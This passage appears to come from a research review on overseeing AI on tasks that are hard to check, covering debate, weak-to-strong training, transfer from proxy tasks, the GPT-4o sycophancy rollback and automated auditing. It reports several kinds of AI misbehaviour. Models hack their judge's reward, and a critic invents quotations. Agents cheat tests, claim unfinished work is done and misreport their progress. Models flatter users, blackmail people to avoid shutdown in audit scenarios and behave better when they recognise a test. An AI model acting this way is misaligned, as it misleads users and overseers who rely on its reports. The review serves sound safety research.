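*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates about QuALITY passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested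 debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These debates did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question without a debate.

A debater who has read the passage can quote the sentence that settles the question, so debate gives the judge information as well as arguments. People who assess a model's safety may also lack information, for example if a log leaves out most of an agent's actions. But if they have read all the evidence and still weigh it wrongly, quotations won't help, and the second kind of experiment is the better guide.

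Debate has beaten consultancy more reliably than it has beaten an unaided judge, partly because consultancy can be so bad. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges in a 2023 experiment often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Julian Michael, who led that experiment, says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in another study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes right and wrong consultants equally often scores exactly 50%, because every wrong consultant it believes cancels out a right one.

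Michael and his colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge could see the story only through the debaters' quotations. Debate still did better than consultancy. The judge became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, and no version of consultancy had a significant effect of this kind.

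### When a critic has something to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help when nothing is hidden from the judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Three pairings, which involved the most capable models, met the conditions, and in these debate gave significantly better results than consultancy. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken.

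Most of the benefit came from one independent critique. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer might do almost as well with a single critique as with a full debate.

Developers can test these conditions in advance only where there is an answer key. A developer who wants a critic for safety assessments can't easily find out whether it judges the evidence better than the assessor does. An assessor who trusts a confident but mistaken critic may do worse than one who works alone.

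### Training on the outcome of a debate

The experiments so far mostly tested whether debate helps a judge decide. A model in training also has many chances to find the judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can stop the model from exploiting them. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge.

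In this experiment, a Gemini model solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team had the correct answers but did not use them in either kind of training.

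Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that imitated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

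| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, a measure known as the performance gap recovered (PGR). Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. On a fuzzy task, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

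The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured, so the team limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This differs from the finding that rebuttals add nothing, probably because that study did not train its models and this judge was especially weak.

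Kenton and colleagues think that training current models to debate leads them to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

In a separate test, the team used the correct answers to train the critic alone. It quickly became good at recognising which solutions were right, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Leike hoped that a flaw would be easy to confirm once a critic had pointed it out, but in this test a critic that could recognise correct solutions still struggled to convince a weaker judge.

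Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether these benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

### Debate about contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to questions on which people hold opinions. It asked human judges about claims related to COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains among people who began with mainstream views and those who began with sceptical ones. Consultancy did worse, and tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

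Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In several experiments, 507 people acted as judges. Each chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by a strong AI model, and chose again. The team arranged for about half the judges in each experiment to start with a false belief about the subject.

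| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate is statistically significant, but it may overstate the effect of debate. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other group did not, so some of the rise could be a return to that level. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the team could not distinguish from chance.

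Combining several people's verdicts by vote after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident voters raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people also discussed the question, the discussion added nothing, which is similar to the result at NeurIPS.

Debate was less reliable for model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The team also formed panels of models and instructed some members to hold false beliefs. Enlarging the panels from three members to seven made no significant difference. When seven copies of the same model deliberated, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, although this could be chance. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. One would expect this pattern if copies of a model share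 mistakes that deliberation can't correct.

Some of these claims are contested, but each is either true or false, and the experimenters knew which. The judges were also non-experts, standing in for experts who will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Someone who has never heard of mirror life mainly lacks facts, which a debater can supply. A specialist who reviews safety evidence may know all the facts but share a mistaken assumption with the rest of the field. Debate might help with that too, but only if a debater questions the assumption and the specialist takes the objection seriously. Non-experts may be more willing than specialists to change their minds.

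### Fuzzy tasks that come with labels

Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. This is direct evidence that these methods may not carry over easily, but it is hard to weigh because he does not describe the tasks, the methods or the scores.

The team's tentative explanation was that its labelled tasks don't benefit from reasoning. Suppose people judging which of two replies is more offensive are right 75% of the time at a glance and 76% after an hour's thought. Even a perfect aid to reasoning could then add only one percentage point, which a noisy experiment would probably miss. Careful reasoning makes a large difference in competition maths, so a critic can help much more there.

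If the explanation is correct, the cause may be how researchers get their labels. They can label a question confidently only if experts agree on the answer, and experts probably agree more often when the answer is obvious to them at once than when it takes long reasoning. The fuzzy tasks that are easiest to use in an experiment would then be the ones where help with reasoning matters least. A safety assessment does require long reasoning, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether debate or critics can improve one.

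Other explanations fit equally well. The labels may have been wrong too often, or the models meant to help may have understood the tasks no better than the judges did. Giving judges more time without any assistance could test Leike's guess. If they become much more accurate, the task does benefit from reasoning, and the techniques must have failed for another reason.

Leike doesn't think this problem has to delay the automation of alignment research. He says that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, and that researchers can already measure progress in several other areas. For instance, they can use PGR to compare methods of supervising a strong model, including weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model provides the labels. But calculating PGR requires the correct answers, so a good score shows that a method works on questions somebody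 can already answer.

That requirement also limits how weak the judges in these experiments can be. Researchers usually make judging hard by taking something away, such as the passage, the chance to run a program, or all but 45 seconds of the time. They know how to remove this handicap, and often got the answer key by removing it. On a hard-to-supervise task, people get the answer wrong even with unlimited time. Wen's judges, however, could probably have avoided many of their mistakes by reading for longer, since QuALITY's key came from people who read without a time limit.

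Most of these tasks also require the judge to choose between two answers or decide whether one answer is right. An assessor deciding whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 20% must also judge how much the pieces of evidence depend on one another, and people disagree about whether debate can help with that.

Researchers could better approximate a judge who cannot see the right answer by using experts as judges and choosing questions on which their whole field was once wrong. For example, they could give specialists the original evidence for a widely accepted finding that other laboratories later failed to reproduce, and test whether a critic or a debate makes them doubt it. The specialists would have to be people who had not heard about the failure, and the models' training data would have to end before it.

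## Experiments on transfer from checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

If nobody can reliably judge a model's work on a task, a developer can train it on a different task with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this already happens. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning with the earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and its skills didn't carry over well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and picked up abilities that nobody had trained it for, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

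Amodei expects reinforcement learning to expand from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said developers add these tasks so that models generalise, not to teach each skill separately. Patel suggested that so much emphasis on verifiable tasks showed a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei answered that "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He still had a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

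Models write well, but as Bowkis and colleagues argue, this probably comes from feedback on writing itself, so it doesn't show that skill has spread from mathematics. Amodei sorts tasks by whether a program can check them, and the Institute by whether people can judge them. Even a brilliant novel by a model would not settle the disagreement, because readers can tell whether a novel is good.

This reply only removes one piece of evidence for transfer. To test transfer directly, researchers would have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then measure its work on a fuzzy task for which it had received no feedback. Several experiments come close.

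### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, studied what will happen when people supervise models that know more than they do. They kept the task the same but made the teacher weaker, using a small model in place of the people.

First, they trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples and made mistakes. A much larger model, the strong student, learned from those faulty labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

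PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the copy trained by the perfect teacher 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points separating the supervisor from that copy, so the PGR is 60%. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, would have a PGR of zero.

A student model can outperform its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge. A large model trained on millions of reviews can probably already tell when a reviewer is unhappy, so labels that are right most of the time may be enough to teach it which distinction the trainer wants.

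Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much initial training as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
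| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Simple changes to training sometimes helped a lot. On the language tasks, the team added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several such methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a variant of this one. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but not on the preference task.

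The extra term probably worked by keeping students from learning the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on the preference task, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

The preference task matters most for RLHF because it is what reward models learn to do. In his 2024 talk, Leike said the nearly flat results were some evidence that RLHF will not scale. People can usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer is good. Once they can't, they will be the weak supervisors, and if the same pattern holds, training on their feedback will leave much of a strong model's ability unused. He added that this is an analogy, since people are not small models.

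The analogy may overstate how well human supervision would work. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and will probably imitate human judgement easily. A small model's mistakes seemed hard for their student models to imitate, and larger students copied fewer of them. In early tests, students also generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. A shared human weakness for confident prose is regular and easy to learn, so it is the kind of error likely to hurt generalisation. The students had also been trained on text by people who were good at these tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

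Even a PGR of 100% on the preference task would not solve the problem of misleading feedback. The "correct" labels in that task are people's own choices, so a model that reached 100% would only match one trained to predict what people like.

### Gains that stay at home

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to longer, interactive tasks, such as shopping on a website. Strong models trained on a weaker model's attempts did better than the weaker model and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert attempts.

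Results for reward models are less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each student on one of three collections of helpfulness comparisons, or one of three collections of harmlessness comparisons, and tested it on the other two of the same kind. The training and test collections shared the same underlying question but differed in their prompts, answer style and labelling rules.

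Many gains shrank or disappeared. In one harmlessness test, an ordinary student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on the collection it had trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another. A different method produced gains of 10 and 6 points on two unfamiliar helpfulness collections, but left the student almost 16 points worse than its supervisor on the familiar one. Le and colleagues got a better balance by penalising students whose internal representations moved far from those of the original model, but one of their students was still 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on an unfamiliar collection.

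Their results also show why PGR should be interpreted carefully. It ranged from −1,315% to 1,538%, because the formula divides by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, which can be small. If the supervisor scores 70.0% and the ceiling is 70.1%, a student that scores 71.5% has a PGR of 1,500% after gaining only 1.5 points. This matters now that researchers have begun to give AI agents the goal of raising PGR.

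### Predicting which idea will work

A funder would like to know which of two projects will succeed before paying for either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, turned part of this problem into a task with an answer key. (Jiaxin Wen also led the experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.)

The team collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and removed the results from the descriptions. A model had to predict which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs labeled with the winner and tested it on 1,585 others. Every test pair included at least one method that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the model could look up only older papers.

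Accuracy rose from 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted the answer as right only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and stuck to its choice would score 50%. They describe the untrained models as no better than random, which is true only against the 50% baseline.

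They also recruited 25 researchers who worked on language models and gave them 45 difficult pairs. The majority of five experts chose the winner 22 times, and the trained system did so 29 times. The experts often chose mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. They mostly seem to have been guessing, because each expert agreed with the majority of their own group 75% of the time, and five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time.

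The hardest test used unpublished ideas, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system judged 21 of 33 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is promising but weak.

It is also unclear what the system learned. To look for shortcuts, the team tested 289 features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as a focus on a specialised problem. The system's accuracy averaged 81% when a feature pointed to the winning idea and 69% when it pointed to the losing one. So the system does not depend on any one of these features, but Wen and colleagues can't rule out that it relies on others.

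### From language to molecules

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the idea with a much smaller model and tested whether the skill carries over to other fields. The researchers built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. The training pairs all concerned language processing, while a second test used recent methods from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The model again got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly in both orders.

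| Model | Language processing | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8-billion-parameter model, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Training on language processing more than tripled the small model's accuracy in other fields, which is evidence of transfer. But accuracy in language processing would have been a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The model trained to name the winner scored 31 points lower in new fields and lost its entire lead over GPT-5. Some of that drop came from the test, because the language test left out the pairs with the closest scores, while the other test kept every pair. GPT-5, which had no special training, lost 15 points, so harder pairs may explain about half of the drop.

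The trained models did better on 1,750 pairs that Wen's team built from a range of AI fields. The model trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on these pairs, compared with 20.1% for the original model.

Safety assessors also have to explain their conclusions, and this training did not reliably teach models to do that. Mule and colleagues gave the model 3 points for naming the right winner, took away 3 for the wrong one, and added or subtracted up to one point for the format. One version stopped reasoning partway through training and gave only its verdict. When the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before its verdict. That version still got 72.7% of the language pairs right. The version that reached 49.1% in other fields tended to give shallow reasons, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the description contained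 no dates. Models trained first on a small set of explanations taken from papers, and then with a different algorithm, did produce coherent reasoning, but the reward did not require that reasoning to be the true basis for the verdict.

In both projects, the model is rewarded for predicting a benchmark score. That is far better than predicting a reviewer's opinion, because an experiment can show that everyone's expectations were wrong. But predicting scores is only part of resource allocation, since a funder must also decide whether the benchmark measures anything important and whether the better method is worth its cost. Also, all the training examples come from ideas that somebody chose to test and publish.

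### Learning taste from citations

Citations are a cheaper source of labels, and almost every published paper has them. A developer can take two papers from the same field and year and reward a model for picking the one that other researchers later cited more. After enough pairs, the model might learn to recognise promising work from a short description.

This method rewards the model for predicting how researchers receive a paper. They may cite it because it is true and important, because its topic is fashionable, or because they want to refute it. More data won't remove a shared taste for fashionable topics, just as it won't correct judges who all overrate polish. Pairing papers from the same field and year removes the advantage of large fields and older papers, but not of popular ideas within a field. A model trained on the reception of physics papers in 1880 would have learned to favour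 work on the luminiferous aether, an idea physicists later abandoned.

Using such a model to allocate money could also make its predictions come true. If funders support the topics it recommends, more people will work on those topics and cite one another, and the next version will be trained on data that seems to confirm the recommendations.

Citations still contain some information that a panel of reviewers lacks, because they come from many people, often years later, after some follow-up experiments have failed. A funder might learn most from cases where predicted citations and predicted results disagree. If one model predicts that an idea will become popular and another predicts that it will lose to a simple alternative, a small pilot could be well worth its cost.

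### Forecasting events

Forecasting is closer to safety assessment because both produce a probability. The news supplies the answers, so a developer can train a model on thousands of questions that have already resolved, as long as the model has not read about the outcomes. Wen and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and colleagues that was trained on past questions, can search for relevant articles, and forecasts at about the human level. Mule and colleagues cite two more projects from 2025 that trained models specifically to forecast.

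Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Confident prose does not reduce the penalty, which depends only on those two numbers. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 20% receives an average penalty of 0.160, and one who says 2% receives 0.192. Stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, so the reward favours honest estimates.

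The incentive becomes very weak for rare events. Saying 2% when the truth is 20% adds 0.0324 to the average penalty. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% is also a large mistake in a safety assessment, but it adds only 0.000081, 400 times less. A model trained on a mixture of questions therefore gains little from getting such cases right. A score based on the logarithm of the probability penalizes this error more heavily, but the developer still needs many rare events, or many near misses, to learn which estimates are accurate.

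Forecasting could also teach a model to combine evidence that isn't independent, which is one of the hardest parts of a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on sets of correlated events. Suppose two factories each have a 10% chance of missing a delivery. If their problems are unrelated, both will miss 1% of the time. If both ship through the same port and strikes there cause most delays, both might miss 8% of the time. Over many such questions, the outcomes would expose a forecaster who always multiplies the two probabilities.

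A model that learned this lesson about ports might apply it to ten safety experiments that share an assumption. But it would first have to identify the assumption, and it gets no practice at that from news about deliveries.

### When a proxy deserves trust

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a training proxy much closer to the true task. A developer wants a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest, but trains the first model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might work because predicting those results well could require a detailed understanding of why models behave as they do.

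The accuracy of the tests also limits how good the training can be. Suppose an honesty test gives the right verdict on 70% of models. If a model predicts the test perfectly and reports the test's verdicts as its own, it will be wrong about the honesty of the other 30%. The developer will see a score of 100% and no sign of these errors.

Bowkis and colleagues say the proxy can be trusted only if doing well on it is a reliable sign of doing well on the true task. This link must still hold for the cases the model meets after training, and the model must stay skilled on those cases. They worry less about the move to new cases because developers can keep training on data from the model's actual use. That would help the model stay good at the proxy, whose answers the developer can see, but it would not reveal that the link with the true task had broken.

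Training on a checkable task may also weaken the link between skill at that task and skill at the fuzzy one. Children who know many words usually read well, but drilling a child on word lists will improve their vocabulary score more than their reading. Similarly, models that forecast well today may also weigh safety evidence well, because both skills come from general ability. Training on forecasting alone could improve a model's forecasts without improving how it weighs safety evidence.

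A developer can't directly measure whether a skill transfers from the proxy task to the true one, because nobody can evaluate the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or find a better way to evaluate the true task, for example with scalable oversight. If the second approach worked well enough, the developer could train on the true task and would need a proxy only to save money.

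Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about the first approach. He notes that people often trust work they can't check because of how it was produced. Someone who can't follow string theory, for example, may still trust a textbook on it because physics professors wrote it. Trusting an AI model this way requires understanding how it generalises from work people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith expects AI to become good at empirical research first, since experiments help people evaluate the results. Those systems could then run a huge number of experiments on generalisation before anyone relied on them for questions that only argument can settle.

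He acknowledges that deciding whether to trust such a research system is itself partly a conceptual task, because someone would have to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. A scheming model could also ruin these experiments by behaving well wherever it expected people to check.

### Testing transfer on questions with late answers

Researchers can study transfer without a complete theory by using fuzzy tasks whose answers they can find some other way. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds: research that finished after a model's training data ended, and work that specialists can judge but novices can't. A team could train each copy of a model on a different proxy, such as forecasting or research prediction, and see which copy does best on these tasks without any feedback on them. Older and weaker models would be especially useful, because more research has finished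 since their training data ended.

Wen's test on 33 unpublished pairs is a small example of the first kind. A larger test could include broader questions, such as which of two research programmes would still look worthwhile five years later, though someone would have to judge that too.

Both kinds of task leave out some of the hardest cases. Completed research covers only questions that people found a safe and affordable way to answer. When specialists provide the answers, an experiment can show that training on a proxy corrects mistakes that novices make, but it can't show that the training corrects mistakes the specialists also make.

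The choice of test tasks also matters. If Mule's team had tested only on language processing, they would have reported 77% and missed the drop to 46%. Researchers could hold out whole kinds of tasks, some close to the training proxy and some far from it, and plot how performance changes with distance. A steep decline would be a good reason not to trust the model with a safety assessment. If performance barely declined across many fields, the case for trust would be much stronger, although it would still assume that questions nobody can safely check resemble those that somebody eventually checked.

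## Reports of models at work on hard-to-check tasks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. This is a well-documented case of flawed feedback causing trouble in a released product, but laboratory experiments can't show how often such trouble occurs.

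### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training and testing.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

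Changes that pass when tested separately can easily fail in combination. Suppose an honest answer normally outscores a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, so training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not describe any experiment in which it removed one change at a time. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions ChatGPT received before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to differences that could also have produced the flattery.

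OpenAI's decision about whether to release the update was itself a fuzzy task. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they mostly complained about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

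The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section against it. The user trial and the new reward signal both measured approval. If users like flattery, the reward teaches the model to flatter them, and the model then does well in the trial for the same reason. The only other kind of evidence was the testers' unease.

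OpenAI has since promised to block launches over testers' doubts like these, even when user trials look good. That rule would have stopped this update, but one case isn't enough to show how much weight to give testers' doubts. Those doubts would be a poor guide if testers also had them about most of the updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens.

The company at least recognized the problem within two days of completing the release, and it began the rollback the next day. A developer that misjudged a more dangerous model might not get the chance to withdraw it.

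### Work that only looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes a problem that is harder to recognise than flattery. He often runs AI agents on long, difficult projects with little supervision. In his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

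In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that he could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they only ran the old code. In its report, the model said it had kept the old versions to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

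Another time, a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. This is very close to the theoretical example in which RLHF teaches an agent to hide failed installations from a user who sees only a short log.

Greenblatt hasn't seen these models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. When asked whether they had followed all their instructions, they usually admitted at once that they had not. They came closest to lying when he set up a check that let a model stop only after it declared a checklist complete. The model sometimes declared the list complete without finishing it.

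He also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which helped. But some reviewers believed misleading reports, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that made honest progress. With prompts and checks he designed for his own projects, he solved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

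Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. Suppose a grader can see when a model tries a difficult step and fails, but often misses when the model skips it. Silently skipping the step then earns a higher reward than trying and failing. Over many tasks, the model could learn a general tendency to make its work look successful, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. He suspects this is mostly learned habit rather than a deliberate plan to deceive.

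This explanation fits the behaviour, but Greenblatt infers it without having seen the training. Some of the behaviour may have simpler causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching the limit on how much text it could handle at once, and Greenblatt says he can't tell whether many of his examples reflect bad motives or a lack of ability.

He gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be much smaller within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will have almost disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks are for current ones. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and judging the work is about as hard as doing it. By April 2027, users should be able to tell whether the first two forecasts were right. The last is harder to test because it requires judging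 work that people judge badly.

All this is mainly one person's experience. Greenblatt says that ordinary programming with close supervision should go better, and some people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He changed projects around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't compare the two models cleanly. His examples include only the failures he noticed, and he may have missed many others on the tasks that are hardest to check.

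### Tasks that cannot be done

If developers set a task that has no solution, such as writing code that passes two contradictory tests, any claim of success must be false. They can therefore measure false claims of success without judging the quality of the work.

According to developers' reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Greenblatt gives a cheating rate of about 20% for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, even under clear instructions not to cheat, and says that earlier models had similar rates. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because cheating a test differs from lying about the result, and the instructions differed too.

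Differences in how many of their tasks are beyond the model help to explain why users have such different experiences. Suppose a model solves every task within its ability, and on the others it cheats and claims success 45% of the time. If 10% of a user's tasks are beyond the model, about 5% of its claimed successes will be false. If half are beyond it, as they might be for someone who keeps testing its limits, the figure rises to about 31%.

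### Automated auditing

Leike's evidence on current models is more encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved*, he calls automated auditing Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or an AI system that faces shutdown unless people come to harm. It tries to get a second model, the target, to misbehave. A third model reads the record of the interaction and judges the target's behaviour.

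By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models Anthropic released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike says that OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around then, and that GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies often worked. For example, his team created some training examples and prompts about agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the people it works for, such as by blackmailing them to avoid shutdown. The measured rate of this behavior has been close to zero since Sonnet 4.5.

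A model that recognises an audit might behave well only during the audit. Anthropic measured its models' internal workings to estimate how much this mattered, and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. Leike concludes that test recognition played a minor role in the improvement, but he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

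Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models that Greenblatt accuses of overselling their work. Both accounts may be accurate, because a judge can spot a threat by reading the transcript but may have to inspect a large project to check a model's claim that it is finished. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often trusted the model's report instead.

Greenblatt suggests other reasons why his experience differs from Anthropic's published assessments. Developers work to improve their models' scores on the tests they have, so those scores may improve faster than behaviour in general. He sees the worst behaviour on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and a fixed set of tests falls further below that limit with each new model. He also suspects that commercial pressure makes companies understate problems.

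Leike says his team can still read and understand what its models produce, which helps it write training data, check transcripts and notice when a score is misleading. He acknowledges that once people can no longer follow the models' actions, improving alignment will feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

### Agents with a score to raise

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did alignment research. They looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. A server scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered (PGR). Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success.

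The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the researchers worked for perhaps 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days, and only tuned existing methods. Still, the result shows how fast cheap agents can search through ideas when they get feedback on which ones work.

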